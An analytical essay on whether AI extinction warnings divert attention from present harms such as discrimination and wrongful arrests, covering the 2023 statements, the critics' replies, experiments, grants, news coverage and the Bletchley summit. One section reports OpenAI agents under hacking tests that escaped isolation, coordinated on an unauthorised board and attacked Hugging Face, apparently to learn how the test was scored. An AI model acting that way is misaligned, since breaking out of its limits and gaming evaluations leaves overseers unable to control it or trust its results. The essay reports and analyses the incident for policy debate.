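
### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a much shorter statement. Its signatories wanted the world to make preventing human extinction through AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and they gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples of those risks. According to Goudarzi (2023), more than 350 people signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most current AI.

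The word "alongside" makes this a request to add AI to a list of priorities, but the list is short and contains only catastrophes. Anyone who worked on racial discrimination or domestic violence could reasonably ask where those problems ranked.

Brauner and Chan, two volunteers who had helped draft the 2023 extinction statement and collect signatures, replied in TIME. Their article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argues that present harms and extinction risk share causes. One is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. For example, a health system wanted to give care to the patients with the greatest need, but its algorithm measured need by past spending. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. Another cause is that competition and weak accountability encourage organisations to use AI before checking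 it properly. The Dutch tax authority, for instance, relied on AI risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, which pushed them into poverty.

Brauner and Chan propose independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and democratic control over computing power and data. They also want AI companies to spend less on making their systems smarter and more on making them safe and studying their social effects. This shift would not take money from other causes, such as women's refuges.

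The two problems overlap only partly, and Brauner and Chan admit that the work sometimes differs. An independent auditor might have caught the Dutch system. They also suggest that governments monitor the largest uses of computing power, but this probably wouldn't have caught it, since a tax office doesn't need a giant data centre to score its claimants. The families also needed their money back, which research on controlling superintelligence wouldn't have achieved.

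### Hinton, Gebru and Whittaker

Four weeks earlier, Hinton, who had just left Google, told CNN's Jake Tapper that he wanted to "blow the whistle" on machines that were getting smarter than people, as Korn reported. *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, a forum post, transcribes what followed. Tapper asked whether Hinton wished he had done more to support earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru. Hinton replied that their concerns were rather different from his and that it is easier to speak out after leaving a company. He added that theirs "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

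In the technical sense this is hardly controversial, because biased software doesn't threaten to end humanity and so isn't an existential risk as Bostrom defined the term. But Tapper had asked about support for colleagues, not which danger was greater, and Hinton gave the smaller scale of their concerns as part of his answer. Someone can believe that an AI takeover would be far worse than discrimination and still stand up for a researcher who loses her job over her concerns about discrimination.

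Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, left Google in 2019 after organising employees against a military contract. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called it "stunning" that anyone could say the harms AI was already doing to Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs weren't existential. She took Hinton's remark to mean "Those aren't existential to me". She also said he had shown no solidarity when she, Gebru and Mitchell were taking risks inside Google.

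Gebru similarly told Rolling Stone India that Hinton was nowhere to be seen when Google fired her. Hinton told the magazine that he had never dealt with Gebru at Google and had kept quiet because colleagues he trusted disagreed about the case. He still considered the possibility that digital intelligence will replace humans a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination, though he said that these too "need to be confronted urgently".

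Whittaker and Hinton disagreed partly because they used "existential" differently. She applied it to harms that can ruin or end somebody's life, whereas he meant threats to humanity as a whole. Agreeing on a definition wouldn't end the dispute, because they also disagreed about where effort should go. Hinton wanted "a lot of resources" for AI risk, according to Fortune (2023), while Whittaker thought his warnings distracted people from the corporations that control AI.

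Critics of the 2023 warnings often made several complaints at once: that the scenarios were speculative, that the warnings helped AI companies, and that people already suffering harm were being pushed aside. Evidence against one complaint may not weaken the others.

### Are the scenarios too speculative?

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that extinction through AI is possible but too unlikely to be a global priority. They say that when one species has wiped out another, it has competed for resources, hunted its victims or changed their environment, and that AI does none of these on its own. AI depends on people for power, chips and raw materials, so a superintelligence would have a reason to keep people alive until machines could run every mine, factory and power station without them. Because robotics lags far behind software, people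 would notice machines approaching that point and have many chances to intervene, which Richards and colleagues call checkpoints.

Hinton answered the point about physical dependence by saying that a clever enough system wouldn't need to pull levers if it could persuade people to pull them. Richards and colleagues reply that the practical defence is to teach people to resist manipulation by the AI that exists now, much as companies train their staff to recognise phishing emails. That would help, but many trained people still fall for phishing.

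They also compare the argument for putting AI first to Pascal's wager, in which the infinite cost of hell makes belief in God rational however unlikely God's existence may be. This comparison is weaker because the losses in Bostrom's calculation are enormous but finite, and many people who fear an AI catastrophe put its probability at several per cent. Richards and colleagues think the probability is much lower, which is a disagreement about facts.

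Richards and colleagues' best argument for the older concerns is that governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers have only so much time. The two goals could also conflict. A ban on publishing powerful models might make a rogue system less likely, but it could also make AI companies less transparent and strengthen monopolies. Richards and colleagues also claim that putting existential risk first could harm work on known problems, but that putting known problems first would not harm work on existential risk. But if attention is limited, an hour spent on labour policy is also an hour not spent on controlling superintelligence. Their claim holds only if work on present harms also prevents extinction, or if extinction is too unlikely for the lost hour to matter.

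### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which made it harder to argue that loss of control is purely hypothetical. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that the agents were being tested on their hacking abilities at the time. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main purpose was to find out how the test was scored.

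Whittaker had said in 2023 that people could still unplug the servers. That was still true in July 2026, but people first had to know which servers to unplug. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible and move to contain them until 20 July. This delay is also a problem for Richards and colleagues, because a checkpoint is useful only if somebody notices that a system has reached it.

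The attack is much weaker evidence about extinction. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a state with no clear path to regaining control, and OpenAI regained it. The agents seem to have been seeking information about a test, which is very different from seeking power over humanity, and the break-in did no known harm to ordinary people. Carlsmith's argument for an AI catastrophe requires misaligned systems to seek power and then take it from humanity as a whole. The attack supports the early part of that argument by showing that a leading company can build capable agents and fail to foresee what they will do, but it doesn't show that such agents could defeat a determined human response.

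The break-in was also a present harm to a company, and investigators could study what the agents had done. Even people who think superintelligence is a fantasy have good reason to want AI companies to keep their agents under control.

### Do the warnings serve AI companies?

Gebru argued on Reimagining the Internet that talk of extinction helps AI companies in two ways. It leads legislators, she said, to discuss new bodies to manage imaginary machines, when existing agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission could be acting against companies over stolen data, low pay and unsafe products. It also makes the products sound more powerful than they are, so people buy and trust them. She mentioned a doctor who assumed ChatGPT's diagnoses must be accurate.

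Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the May statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Rumman Chowdhury, who formerly led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, told Rolling Stone India that the warnings portray the people who build a dangerous technology as the only people able to deal with it.

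Brauner and Chan answer that most signatories of the statement were academics who didn't work for industry. Richards and colleagues think the warnings do harm but believe most people giving them are sincere. One of those colleagues, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google, so not everyone in the industry plays up the danger.

These replies answer Baker but not Gebru, whose argument is about the warnings' effects. An honest warning can help sell chatbots or distract legislators as much as a dishonest one. Researchers have since tested whether the warnings drew attention away from present harms.

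More recent events give some support to both sides. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that superintelligence was arriving and that humanity might lose control of it. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes the statistician Will Fithian, who noticed that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it. A company that warns of the danger and keeps building is behaving much as Gebru would expect. But politicians responded to Wang by renewing calls to ban superintelligence, which his own laboratory is trying to build, so the warning was risky if he meant it as a sales pitch.

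### The people already harmed

Mitchell also made an objection that would hold even if the warnings were accurate and did not benefit the companies. Fortune (2023) quotes her as saying that it is "a privilege" for Hinton to jump past discrimination, hate speech and pornography made of women without their consent. Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, asks in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* whose needs come first when people talk about risk, since AI's present harms fall mostly on groups that were already worse off.

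The evidence for these harms was good. Joy Buolamwini and Gebru had found that facial-analysis software misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent for white men. In 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking because of a false facial-recognition match. They held her for eleven hours, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

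Chowdhury thinks people who fear extinction tend to be rich, white or male enough to escape structural inequality, so their biggest problem is whether AI could set off a nuclear weapon. This may well explain why some people find extinction more gripping than harms such as false arrests, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about superintelligence.

Hinton said in his CNN interview that an AI takeover would be bad for everyone, so "we're all in the same boat". Extinction would kill both Hinton and Woodruff, but that shared risk doesn't make up for those eleven hours or protect the next woman the software misidentifies. Feminist writers have taken this complaint further, and it doesn't depend on any estimate of how likely catastrophe is.

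Some of the people who signed the 2023 letters responded. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute joined Encode Justice, a youth organisation, in a letter calling for American policies on both present harms and emerging threats. In February 2024, it joined The Elders, a group of former statesmen and stateswomen, in a letter calling for action on climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons as well as AI. Both letters presented AI alongside other problems, and neither called for work on those problems to stop.

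### Bannon, Ansari and the top of the list

Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, came closer to telling people to drop another concern. In December 2025, he attacked the commentator Ben Shapiro in a speech at AmFest, a large conservative conference. The American right was then quarrelling bitterly over Israel and over media figures such as Nick Fuentes, Candace Owens and Tucker Carlson. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), Bannon dismisses the quarrel as "all noise" and compares it to a high-school cafeteria. He calls AI "the central issue of our time".

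But the concern Bannon dismissed was a fight within his own party, and he didn't propose to take money from the poor or stop prosecuting violent husbands. He was also looking for a theme for the 2026 midterm elections. Much of what he says about AI is about whether "the tech bros" or the American people run the country. That is close to Whittaker's complaint about corporate control, although she thought talk of superintelligence distracted from that problem.

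In Congress, the demands became more specific. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules are in place, and create a Cabinet-level agency. After Wang's warning in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari said that Congress's "top priority" must be to rein in frontier laboratories, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams also reports Hinton's warning that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. In 2023, he had called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and refused to sign the letter asking for one because he thought China would carry on.

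Richards and colleagues once asked why anyone who thought extinction plausible didn't want to stop all AI research immediately. They suspected that most researchers would be unwilling to draw that conclusion, and took this as a sign that few people really believed in the danger. Ansari, Sanders and Casar have since moved much of the way towards that conclusion.

Only one issue can be the top priority, so although Ansari didn't ask Congress to abandon anything, a bill on childcare or domestic violence might wait while members argued about AI. Other causes would lose mainly legislative time, since a pause takes little public money and most of its direct cost falls on AI companies. Sanders wanted a pause and a ban together with a moratorium on data centres and an end to the greed of "Big Tech oligarchs", so he was adding AI to an existing campaign about economic power.

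The critics called most clearly for a concern to be dropped. In 2023, DAIR wrote that the focus should not be on imaginary digital minds. In November 2026, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein said that there was no risk of superintelligence and that the danger was "the technofascists". Richards and colleagues, more moderately, wanted some research on extinction to continue at a lower priority.

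### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already argued that probabilities of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable for policy. In 2026, they argued that people who warn of extinction are sincere but wrong, and that the warnings make AI less safe. They also think that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. In their view, AI amplifies existing dangers, so society should become better at withstanding those dangers.

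Pandemics are Narayanan and Kapoor's main example. In 2019, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. If that held everywhere, preparation for 8.2 billion people would cost roughly $8 billion to $16 billion a year. At least eleven high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think voters reward politicians more for relief after a disaster than for preventing one.

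Narayanan and Kapoor see the same neglect in computer security, where a chain of failures could shut down most of the internet for a long time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that swarms of AI agents might take over the whole internet. The two find his wording somewhat exaggerated but think the possibility deserves study.

Their complaint about extinction warnings is partly about news coverage. They say the attack on Hugging Face received only a smattering of headlines. When Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, the story got vastly more attention. One person's prediction therefore had more effect on public debate than a security failure that investigators could examine in detail. Yet even warnings of extinction haven't made AI most people's top concern. In Gallup polls, only about half a per cent of Americans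 name AI or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Many more say they are worried about AI when a pollster asks about it, but they worry more about other things.

Spending on resilience is also reprioritisation, since money for vaccine factories could have gone to refuges or schools. But the case for it doesn't depend on estimating the probability of extinction, and people who disagree about superintelligence can support many of the same projects. Shulman and Thornley, who do worry about extinction, would also spend most of their proposed budget on pandemic defence.

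Better hospitals and more secure networks might only slow down a misaligned superintelligence, so someone who expects one within a few years will not find them enough. A pause would do more if that danger is real. If it isn't, a pause would delay whatever good AI could do, while vaccine factories would still be useful in the next pandemic.

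## Experiments and other evidence on whether extinction warnings draw attention from present harms

Gebru, Whittaker and other critics claimed in 2023 that talk of extinction was drawing attention and resources away from people AI had already harmed. This causal claim can be tested, but at first hardly anyone on either side offered evidence. A few researchers have since run experiments on readers, examined grants and news stories, and asked experts which risks they fear most.

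### Four alleged effects of extinction talk

Swoboda and colleagues collected versions of the distraction argument from editorials, interviews and blog posts, and rebuilt it as two premises and a conclusion. According to the first premise, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- it lets technology executives dominate public debate about AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves;
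- it leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks;
- it leads politicians to concentrate their bills on AI systems that don't exist yet.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harms AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and so has an interest in the answers.

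Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that extinction warnings caused the increase, and think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the money and the warnings. They add that more investment could support work on present harms as well as future ones. This is possible, though most investors in AI companies are paying for products.

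Technology executives are prominent in the debate, but academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the May 2023 statement. Swoboda and colleagues attribute the executives' influence to their existing power and resources, and note that tobacco and energy companies dominated earlier policy debates. Those companies usually played down the dangers of their products, whereas the heads of AI companies signed a statement about extinction, so the comparison explains why executives get a hearing but not why they use it to give warnings. Swoboda and colleagues accept that lobbying for self-regulation could distract legislators, but say that companies commonly lobby for it with or without talk of extinction.

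Swoboda and colleagues find little sign that companies dwell on future risks. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "unacceptable" and Google took the feature offline. Whistleblowers at OpenAI complained to the American financial regulator that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks, which looks more like an attempt to limit all talk of harm than to shift attention to future risks. A company could distract people by talking vaguely about future systems and dismissing present harms, but Swoboda and colleagues think this would be risky because frightened politicians may regulate more.

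Their main example from politics is California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. He objected that the bill could burden California's AI companies and that it overlooked smaller, specialised models, which might be just as disruptive. But the critics' complaint is partly about legislators' time, and California's legislators had already spent time passing the bill he vetoed.

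Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. This is a fair assessment of the critics' evidence, but most of the evidence Swoboda and colleagues offer consists of single examples. One apology from Google shows little about how AI companies in general talk to governments. Warnings may also cause distraction even if nobody has yet proved it.

### Three experiments with headlines

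In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how extinction warnings affect people who read them. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the prose would be similar across groups.

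Participants then rated statements about catastrophes, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each problem. They came to think that this question mixed up likelihood with impact, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

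The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average ratings. The last column gives the p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance, and testing that many will produce some false alarms, so they adjusted the p-values upwards. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

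| Experiment | What people rated | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| 1 | AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| 3 | AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
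| 3 | AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 2 | Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Impact of present harms | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | Impact of present harms | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. Six of the seven ratings of present harms went up, although only one increase was significant after adjustment.

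The seventh rating fits poorly with the paper's confident title. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would have less impact, by 0.42 points out of ten, and the adjusted p-value narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The third experiment had more participants and found no such fall, so the earlier result was probably due to chance. However, it recruited only Americans, while half the people in the second experiment were British, so it could not have detected an effect confined to Britain.

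People in the third experiment also thought AI more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to cause them. Yet they gave the two about the same score for impact, which is strange because a catastrophe could end humanity. Perhaps the ten-point scale left too little room to rate extinction above discrimination and job losses, or perhaps extinction is too hard to picture. Either way, these ratings are no evidence that people regard a catastrophe as far worse than the older problems, which is the second premise of the reprioritisation argument.

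People who read the extinction warnings became more worried about catastrophe and stayed about as worried about everything else. On this evidence, the warnings add a concern without reducing others, which is reassuring for people who work on present harms but less so for those who want the public to put extinction first.

### What five headlines cannot show

Participants read five headlines once and answered questions soon afterwards. Months of news about superintelligence might have a larger effect, or people might get used to it. Rating scales also let people rate both extinction and algorithmic discrimination nine out of ten, whereas an editor choosing a lead story or a legislator with time for one bill has to put one first.

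The critics of 2023 often meant that the warnings distracted editors and legislators. An experiment on members of the public can't show whether that happened, except to the extent that politicians follow public opinion. Hoes stated the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

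Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments exactly, but in a related study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which themes would mobilise them to support AI governance. Existential risk did worst, which suggests that extinction warnings are a poor way to mobilise the public. Jobs and children had the most potential. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to see how extinction relates to their own lives. If so, extinction warnings are unlikely to distract most people from concerns about jobs or children, although they may still influence ministers or donors.

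### Laws, searches, followers and grants

For evidence about institutions, Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on Grunewald, who in late 2023 looked for signs that that spring's extinction warnings had drawn attention away from present harms. Grunewald works in AI governance and admits to being closer to the people who worry about extinction. The analysis examines policies, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants, and makes a comparison with environmentalism. Grunewald thinks each kind of evidence is weak on its own.

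The main policy was President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme risks. Joy Buolamwini, whose research had exposed errors in facial-analysis software, called it "quite comprehensive". That year, members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference, though introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. Grunewald counted Britain's AI Safety Summit that November as some evidence that extinction warnings do draw attention from present harms, because it concentrated on extreme risks.

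The executive order is also weaker evidence now than it was in 2023, because President Trump has rescinded it, including its protections against bias. Nothing suggests that he did so out of fear of extinction, but the order no longer shows that American policy addresses both extinction risk and present harms.

Grunewald used Google searches to measure public interest week by week. Searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics", and most of the critics and their organisations rose after the spring of 2023. Interest in AI as a whole was also rising, so Grunewald used a statistical model to separate the effect of extinction talk from that general rise. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), interest in copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, rose by 0.3,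 and interest in Emily Bender rose by 0.4. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

Grunewald treats copyright as the only present harm that may have lost attention. But the estimates also show a small fall in interest in "AI ethics", of 0.1 standard deviations, with a margin of error that excludes zero. The model also assumes that nothing outside it affected interest in both extinction and the other topics. That assumption could easily fail in a week when a company released a new chatbot and an artist sued the company, and Grunewald accepts that the model isn't accurate.

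The critics also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring of 2023, with sudden jumps for Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan. This may be because the quarrel made its participants famous. Someone who followed Bender to watch her argue about superintelligence wasn't necessarily paying more attention to wrongful arrests.

Grants are closer to what the critics worried about. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies also promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without saying when they would spend it.

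This is good evidence that the best-known critics did not lose their funding. But foundations take months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may date from before the warnings. A handful of grants to famous organisations is also weak evidence about smaller ones, or about what funders would have given if nobody had mentioned extinction. A proper test would compare all the money for both kinds of work over several years. Even that would miss some of the effect, because a funder persuaded by the warnings might take money from malaria or education rather than AI ethics.

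A common reply to critics of extinction warnings is that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting people from overfishing or habitat loss. Grunewald doubts that this comparison shows much, because hardly anyone cares about present environmental damage while dismissing the long-term dangers of climate change, so there are few people to make the complaint. Perhaps the complaint would also have been justified. Air pollution contributes to about 10 per cent of deaths worldwide, and governments could have cut it with more immediate benefits to their own citizens than they get from cutting carbon emissions. Exposure to air pollution has fallen in rich countries over the past decade, but it might have fallen faster if climate change had not competed for attention.

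### What the press reported

If talk of extinction dominated the news, stories about AI's harms should mostly be about AI escaping control. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined online news from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to find articles that described negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into seven categories. They found 12,385 such articles, many covering more than one category.

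In the United States, 37.3 per cent of the articles covered social, economic or environmental harms, such as inequality. Deliberate misuse appeared in 31.1 per cent, and discrimination and toxic content in 20.2 per cent. Loss of control falls under unsafe or failing AI systems, a category that appeared in 20 per cent of American articles and at most 21.4 per cent in any of the six countries. This category also includes ordinary failures, such as chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break, so the share of articles about AI escaping control must have been smaller. Stories about AI-assisted biological weapons would count as misuse, but Allaham and colleagues mention very few.

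The categories are broad, however, and critics who want more coverage of discrimination might not welcome everything counted under that heading. The most right-wing American outlets covered discrimination and toxicity in 36.1 per cent of their articles, compared with 24.9 per cent for the most left-wing. Much of the right-wing coverage was about chatbots that supposedly favoured the left, or about Google's Gemini drawing America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and on Porcha Woodruff's wrongful arrest.

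Allaham and colleagues could also read only 17.5 per cent of the articles they identified, partly because many were behind paywalls, so the sample leans towards free news. They report shares for the whole period, without comparing the months before and after the 2023 warnings. Present harms got plenty of coverage, but might have got more if fewer people had been talking about extinction.

### What 272 experts feared most

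Experts influence governments more directly than most newspaper readers do. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI specialists from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all.

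For each risk in their own field, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy on the scale of a civilisation. These were the five most severe risks if governments and companies took no new precautions:

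| Risk | Average severity out of 5 | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between AI developers | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Discrimination is not among them. It was also not among the five risks that most experts chose when Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to name their top three concerns. Those five were weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, disinformation, the loss of a shared sense of reality, and dangerous capabilities.

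This gives some support to people who think catastrophic risks deserve priority over discrimination. But neither list includes misalignment, the usual starting point for stories about an AI takeover, although misaligned systems are one way dangerous capabilities could cause harm. In its reply to the pause letter, DAIR had complained about the concentration of power and the spread of synthetic media, and these experts ranked similar risks alongside weapons. Their answers don't set extinction against every other concern. They gave each of the 24 risks, including discrimination, at least a 5 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 even if governments and companies took sensible, affordable precautions.

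The experts agreed much less than a ranked list suggests. The first and fifth risks are 0.05 points apart on a five-point scale, a gap too small to matter. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most popular choice, but only 26.8 per cent of the experts put them among their top three concerns. If the experts had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have got 12.5 per cent. They disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and other risks with no past cases.

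The probabilities may also be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and the experts estimated severity only for risks they had studied. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, though one tournament defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths rather than one million. Neither threshold is close to extinction. The five-year limit also leaves out any disaster after 2030, when some people who worry about extinction expect the greatest danger.

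### Concern, money and whether moving them is wrong

An experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's measures concern about present harms, so it would not detect a shift in funding. A foundation official could read a warning about extinction, stay just as worried about false arrests, and still move next year's grant from a group that investigates facial recognition to one that studies superintelligence. Conversely, the public might forget about facial recognition while the foundation kept funding the work.

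The critics' best evidence on institutions comes from what officials say. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* compares government documents from before and after the warnings. A 2016 American document and a 2021 European Commission document didn't mention the collapse of society among AI's risks. By September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was repeating the language of the extinction statement. This shows that the warnings reached the top of a government, but not that it stopped addressing any other concern. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, regard the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation as an open question, even after the headline experiments. The research topics that governments' AI institutes chose are a better test than officials'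 statements.

Even proof that money had moved from present harms to extinction risk would not show that anyone had made a mistake. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and focus on the risks AI poses today. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public should assess risks, argues against this. Grunewald came to think that the argument about distraction was itself a distraction, because people who agreed on the size of the risks would soon agree on how much attention each deserved.

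In their Delphi study of 24 risks, Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how easily anyone could reduce them. A foundation official might therefore accept every estimate in the study and still not know where a grant would do more good.

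## How the Bletchley summit and the government AI institutes chose their priorities

Britain is a better test of the distraction argument than any single speech, because its government wrote down what it planned to work on and why. It did this for a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and for a research institute it launched the same week. Fear of the most powerful AI systems motivated both. In February 2025 the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias, and a month later American officials stopped asking their own institute's partners to work on "AI fairness".

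### An agenda for frontier AI

Rishi Sunak, then UK Prime Minister, invited governments, AI companies and researchers to Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre in the Second World War, to discuss frontier AI, general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available. The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names misuse and loss of control as the summit's focus.

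The government wrote that it did not want to play down misinformation, bias, discrimination or mass automation. It thought these were "best addressed" through work already under way at bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, and through Britain's plans for regulating AI. This is an argument about marginal value, since if others are already dealing with discrimination, one more meeting may do more good on a subject that hardly anyone has discussed. But the argument depends on those other bodies doing the work, and few of them could attract as much attention as a prime minister's summit.

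Sunak's own reason was closer to Bostrom's. Computer Weekly quotes him as saying existential risk was not something people needed "to be losing sleep over right now", but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it came about.

The UK government's programme for the first day, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), had four discussions of risk. Three were about misuse, sudden leaps in capability and loss of control, respectively. The fourth covered everything that might go wrong as frontier AI spread through society, so bias shared that session with elections, crime and global inequality.

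The chairs' notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) show that discussion groups used the word "existential" very differently. The group on loss of control concluded that "current models do not present an existential risk", though it couldn't rule out such a risk from future models, and it suggested that a pause in some development might be suitable. The group on society concluded that frontier AI already posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

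Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) with the European Union, and the UK government published it. The declaration calls fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias "critically important" and affirms the urgency of addressing them, but it calls a better understanding of frontier risks "especially urgent". Its agenda covers only frontier risks, and consists of building shared scientific evidence and basing national policies on it. *After the Summit* (2023), an academic commentary, notes that the declaration recognises common concerns that its resolutions leave out. The countries did make a general promise to cooperate on "the broad range of risks". The declaration refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but does not mention extinction.

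The summit is probably the critics' best example of deliberately directing attention to frontier risk. But it was a two-day meeting of about 100 people and had no budget to divert.

### A "missed opportunity"

On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter. They included the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the American union federation AFL-CIO, Amnesty International and Mozilla. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter at length. The signatories called the summit "a closed door event, overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. They wanted it to address workers being fired by algorithm, borrowers being judged by their identity or postcode, and police forces using discredited software to predict crime.

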